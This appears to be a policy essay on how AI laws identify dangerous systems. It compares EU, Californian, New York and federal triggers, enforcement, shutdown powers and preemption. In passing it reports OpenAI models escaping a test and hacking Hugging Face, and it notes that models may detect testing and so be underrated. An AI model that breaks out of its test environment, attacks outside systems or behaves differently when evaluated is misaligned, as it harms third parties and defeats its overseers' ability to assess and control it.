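The Digital Omnibus on AI kept the Act's structure but changed its timetable. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first major group of high-risk duties was due to apply, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Listed uses now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. A major reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready.

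The delay could also weaken claims under the new Product Liability Directive, which requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Victims probably can't rely on the AI Act's high-risk requirements to trigger this presumption until those requirements apply.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual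 turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban is purpose-based because it targets one abuse and leaves the rest of image generation alone, but it applies to more than the people who want to make such pictures. The version negotiators agreed on in May covers three groups, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026): companies that sell a system for this purpose, companies that sell a system without reasonable measures to prevent this use, and deployers. Those measures could include detecting abuse or designing the system to handle prompts safely, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

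The maker of an ordinary image generator therefore has to take precautions even if it finds such pictures repulsive, just as a lighter manufacturer has to plan for children even though it never wanted them as customers. This part of the ban is risk-based because it depends on what the system could produce. It works best on companies that sell a product or run a service. Someone who uses an open-weight model at home to make the pictures for personal use is not a deployer under the Act. Criminal law has to deal with that person, and a separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing such images a crime.

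### Enforcement so far

Nobody could penalise developers of the most capable AI models for ignoring their duties during the first year those duties applied. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

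The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 recipients, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

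In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their models' attacks on outside organisations: how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026 it had not announced a formal investigation, a fine or a recall under these duties.

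A case against either company would be legally uncertain, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but Stanciuc reports that legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If it doesn't, the EU's main rules on dangerous models don't cover the best-documented cases of models doing harm that nobody intended.

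The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

The AI Office is also small for its task. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. Gardhouse and colleagues found that senior technical staff at the AI Office earn between $52,000 and $109,000 a year in basic pay, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and far more at the companies they supervise. A car regulator can test a car by buying one and crashing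 it, but the AI Office needs expensive computers, rare skills and the developer's cooperation to find out what a new model can do.

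## Whether a law can identify dangerous systems in advance

No regulator has enough experts and computers to test every new model thoroughly. Risk-based laws therefore need an easier way to identify models that might be dangerous. Most use a compute threshold, which triggers legal requirements when training a model takes more than a set number of calculations.

A developer can estimate the number of operations training will take before it starts. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight the model uses, for every token of text (a word or part of one). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its open-weight model V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two figures by six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

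More computing has generally produced more capable models, and a compute threshold is easy to administer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what officials must consider when they review SB 53's definitions each year. They should aim for definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria, but outsiders struggle to verify whether a model crosses it because companies rarely publish how much computing they used.

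### Five triggers compared

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | None |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |
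| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed in July 2026) | Computing worth more than $100 million | At least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, which outsiders can use |

The European threshold only creates a presumption, which a provider can dispute, and the Commission can also extend the rules to general-purpose models below it. The American laws use fixed definitions, so SB 53 does not cover a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it is.

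SB 1047 was also broader in that it placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he complained that the bill ignored whether a system is "deployed in high-risk environments" and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered.

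Newsom's complaint about deployment is an argument for purpose-based rules, such as special duties for AI in hospitals. That argument looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests rather than in a customer's product. His warning about small models is an argument for a better way to identify dangerous models, and the protein-design model ESM3 supports it.

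Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto, but only after legislators had narrowed it. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions. A developer that meets the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold has lighter duties, mainly publishing a high-level transparency report.

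The RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used a test based on how much a developer had spent on training. It also covered cheaper models distilled from a frontier model, meaning small models trained to imitate a large one. Amendments made after the governor signed the bill replaced the spending test with the same revenue test as California's.

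### How thresholds age

Better training methods let developers get the same result with less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the abilities it was meant to cover. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a result that needs 10^26 operations today will need a sixth of that next year. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower estimate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months.

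| Time | Operations needed if algorithms improve sixfold a year | Operations needed if efficiency doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At the faster rate, developers would be able to match a model just above California's threshold today with one below the European threshold in about 15 months. At the slower rate, this would take almost four and a half years. A legislature that reviews its definition every few years could keep up only with the slower rate.

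Growing budgets have the opposite effect, because more companies can then afford training runs large enough to cross an unchanged threshold.

Legislators therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. If they want to watch the most advanced models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, they may need to raise it as training budgets grow. Covering every model that can help with a serious cyberattack requires lowering it as algorithms improve, because models that are cheaper to train will be able to help with the same attacks. SB 53's review is meant to keep the definition at "the frontier", so it serves the first aim much better. A legislature that pursued the second aim would soon be regulating the startups that Perault wants to protect.

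Training compute also leaves out some sources of danger. A model may solve harder problems if it has more time to work on them, and several agents may do damage that one would not, but neither the extra time nor the extra agents add to training compute.

### Models below the line

This problem has now arisen in practice. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The consequences for Anthropic depend on the wording of each law.

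SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. One such model is enough, so Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework even if all its other models were smaller. But the framework, transparency reports and incident reports cover only frontier models, so none of these duties would apply to a smaller Claude model, even if it were among the most capable in the world. The amended RAISE Act can be read the same way, since it copies California's approach.

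SB 53 could still cover some of these models, because its count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model is below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model, although the last step was small. The count restarts if the developer trains a new model from scratch with a more efficient method.

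The European Act is more likely than California's SB 53 to cover Claude. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at half California's threshold but five times the EU's. The Act also counts computing used to generate artificial training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would at first have missed the same models as SB 53, because it set the same threshold for the number of operations used in training. From 2027, a state agency could have changed that threshold, whereas under SB 53 officials can only recommend a change to the legislature. The agency could not have removed the requirement that training cost more than $100 million, so the law would still have missed dangerous models that cost less to train.

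A threshold set in dollars can become outdated even faster than one set in operations. Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 operations, so that a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If algorithms improve sixfold in a year while the price of computing halves, the same result costs about $8 million the next year.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has this weakness, but its wording may partly make up for it. The bill covers systems "developed" with computing worth more than $100 million, while SB 53 refers to models "trained" with a certain amount of computing. "Developed" could include failed experiments and earlier versions, which would bring many more models over the threshold. The bill also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update its definitions every year, taking into account the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do and how developers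 make their weights available.

At the other extreme, a 2025 federal bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but required Congress to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress would be slower than an official but harder for a company to lobby in private, and developers would have more warning. Given Kaplan's figures, annual updates by an agency seem better, provided the agency must explain its reasons.

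### Testing what a model can do

A law could avoid becoming outdated by using dangerous abilities themselves as the trigger for regulation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. Researchers then measure how much more often those with help succeed. Some developers already specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without strong safeguards.

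Measuring how much a model raises novices' success rate is much closer to what legislators care about, but the results can be hard to use as a legal trigger. Suppose a law applies to any model that raises the rate by at least 20 percentage points. Researchers test 50 people without the model and 50 with it, and 10% of the first group and 30% of the second succeed. The measured improvement is 20 points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be from 5 to 35. With 500 people in each group, the range would shrink to about 15 to 25 points, which still includes the threshold.

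Tests also come late, because a developer can't know whether it has crossed the threshold until it has trained at least part of the model. By then, thieves could steal the weights or the model could misbehave on the developer's own computers. A poor result may mean that the testers didn't find the best way to use the model, or that the model detected that it was being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for that model, agreed with the company's decision to release it under its existing safeguards but argued that the process for making such decisions was breaking down.

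Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

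Unlike compute, loss would still reflect improvements in algorithms. A legislature could use it alongside other tests, but would first have to require every company to measure it on the same text.

The most practical arrangement is probably to use a simple trigger, such as a compute threshold, to select models for testing, and to require expensive safeguards only where the test results justify them. The threshold can then be low, because a developer whose model turns out to be harmless pays for little more than the test. A low threshold is harder to defend if crossing it leads straight to a ban or a licensing requirement. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and light duties of this kind do reduce the harm from a badly placed threshold.

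### Looking at the company's money

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to cover companies by their research spending avoids much of the difficulty of judging models one by one. If Anthropic trains a better model with less computing power, it would still be recognizable as a leading developer by its research budget. Revenue, which SB 53 uses, is easier to check than research spending because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors.

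A company's revenue may have little to do with what it can build. A startup that has raised $5 billion and hired leading researchers could train a dangerous model before selling anything. Because SB 53 uses a revenue test, the startup would have only the lighter duties, while a spending test would impose the full duties. A large retailer would exceed the revenue threshold but wouldn't be a frontier developer unless it trained a large model.

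The AI Kill Switch Act widens this gap because it covers a company only if the company operates the system or a product that contains it, offers it to outsiders, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A laboratory that keeps its most powerful model for its own research could argue that the bill doesn't apply to that model. The bill would also exempt non-commercial publishers of open weights, although a duty to switch a model off would have little effect on copies they no longer control.

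Each extra condition spares some companies that pose little danger, but it also gives a dangerous one another way to stay outside the law. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on how to implement SB 53, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. It describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. If so, conditions that are too narrow do extra harm, because there will be no official reports on the missed models to reveal the mistake.

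### Leaving the decision to officials

A government could also decide case by case which systems are dangerous, instead of using a fixed definition. This lets officials respond to dangers that no legislator foresaw, and it can be quick.

In June 2026, the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls formally restricted only foreign users, but they led Anthropic to withdraw both models from Americans too.

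Critics object that this denied Anthropic and its customers due process, the principle that people should know what rule they have broken and have a fair chance to respond before the government takes something from them. Without a public explanation, a rival developer couldn't tell what to avoid. American export law also exempts most such decisions from the usual public consultation and from much of the usual court review of agencies. An official could use the same power against a company for political reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

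Officials may have good reasons to keep some details secret for a while. If a model can find a flaw in widely used software, publishing the evidence could help criminals exploit the flaw before anyone repairs it. But the company should still get an explanation and a chance to appeal, and a judge could examine the secret details in private.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a legislature might limit the power to order a shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a defined incident had occurred, and the order would have to be proportionate. A company that received one would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million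 a day.

This part of the bill doesn't require anyone to identify a dangerous system in advance, but the difficulty then lies in defining an incident. One kind of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. That definition is reasonably clear, but it applies only after severe harm has occurred. Another kind is a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. This second definition sets no minimum level of harm, so an official could apply it to a serious escape or to a fairly trivial malfunction.

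The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could include the attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Assembly, OpenAI's models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the test stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the bill has no such definition of "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good argument that the exclusion still applies.

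The U.S. House of Representatives' rival *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend training and internal use as well as deployment, which would deal better with a case like OpenAI's. The Act's test for a developer's precautions is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Considering benefits is sensible, but nobody can reliably calculate either the benefits or the risk, so much would depend on the official's judgement.

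Newsom has also moved towards giving officials more discretion. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Applying standards to every company would make the threshold less important, but would again raise the question of whether small developers could afford to comply.

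### Defining forbidden uses in Colorado

Purpose-based laws also need definitions, and these can be just as troublesome, as Colorado's experience shows. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions about people in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems.

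A law that lists the fields it covers, such as hiring, goes out of date more slowly than one that sets a compute threshold. A tool that ranks job applicants is still a hiring tool if its developer trains the next version with a tenth of the computing. But someone has to decide how much an AI system must influence a decision for the law to apply. Under the Colorado law, an AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to summarise 200 applications, then reads only the summaries. The chatbot makes no recommendation, but if it leaves out an applicant's best qualification, that person could miss out on an interview. The manager might not realise that the law covered this use.

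The law exempted ordinary tools such as calculators and spreadsheets, but not when they were a substantial factor in an important decision. A company therefore still had to determine whether its tool was a substantial factor in such a decision before it could rely on the exemption.

Colorado's law didn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. This was an advantage because intent can be nearly impossible to prove when a company buys a model from someone else and the bias comes from the model's training data. Under a law like Texas's, a prosecutor would need evidence of intent, such as company emails or instructions to the model. Whether a company took reasonable care is easier to investigate, since a court can ask what tests it ran, but companies have to guess in advance which tests a court will expect.

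Colorado's original law never took effect. Legislators postponed it in 2025 to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

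The new version should be easier to obey, because telling an applicant that a company uses AI is simpler than proving that the AI is fair. But it also protects people less, because an applicant who needs the job may have no real choice. Companies disliked the old law partly because it was unclear which uses it covered, but lobbying and the cost of complying also mattered. Colorado is therefore good evidence that purpose-based definitions are hard to write, but weaker evidence that legislators can't write them.

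### Federal law and the states

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither a general law on frontier models nor one that broadly overrides state AI rules. The Trump administration has tried to limit the states without waiting for Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked for a light national standard. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override parts of laws like Colorado's. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws this way. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force.

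The leading bill in Congress comes from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect children and apply their general laws.

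In its July form, the bill would thus have moved much risk-based regulation to the federal government and left most purpose-based regulation to the states. There is a reasonable case for this division, because a model is the same in every state, and states already regulate their own landlords and employers. But a badly chosen federal trigger would apply everywhere, and no stricter state law would cover the systems it missed.

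On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. This would keep some state laws as a second safeguard, but someone would have to compare them with the federal law. If the federal law covered 40 models with light duties and California's covered 10 with strict ones, it wouldn't be obvious which was more protective. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

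### How to tell whether a trigger works

A trigger can fail by missing dangerous systems or by covering harmless ones. A legislature can measure both errors by having researchers run the same tests on a large sample of new models, including small and specialised ones that no current threshold covers. Suppose they test 100 models and find 10 with a dangerous ability. A threshold that covers eight models, six of them dangerous, misses four dangerous models and burdens the developers of two harmless ones. A lower threshold that covers 30 models might catch nine of the 10 dangerous models but burden the developers of 21 harmless ones.

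Whether the lower or higher threshold is better depends on what the law requires for models above it. If it requires a test that costs $1 million, the lower threshold costs $22 million more and finds three more dangerous models, which seems cheap. If it delays every model by a year, the loss from the extra delays could easily exceed the benefit. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison each year, because a threshold that works in 2026 might miss most dangerous models by 2028.

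A regulator could test a purpose-based law by giving several lawyers the same descriptions of real products and measuring how often they agree about which ones the law covers. It would be a real improvement if the definitions left much less doubt than the draft AI Act did in the 2023 exercise with 106 uses. The best evidence on emergency powers would be how often independent reviewers who saw the same secret information agreed with the official's decision.

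California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions, including its threshold of 10^26 operations. Kaplan's disclosure is a strong reason to reconsider that threshold, but the department would need comparable figures from OpenAI, Google and other developers to know whether Anthropic is unusual.
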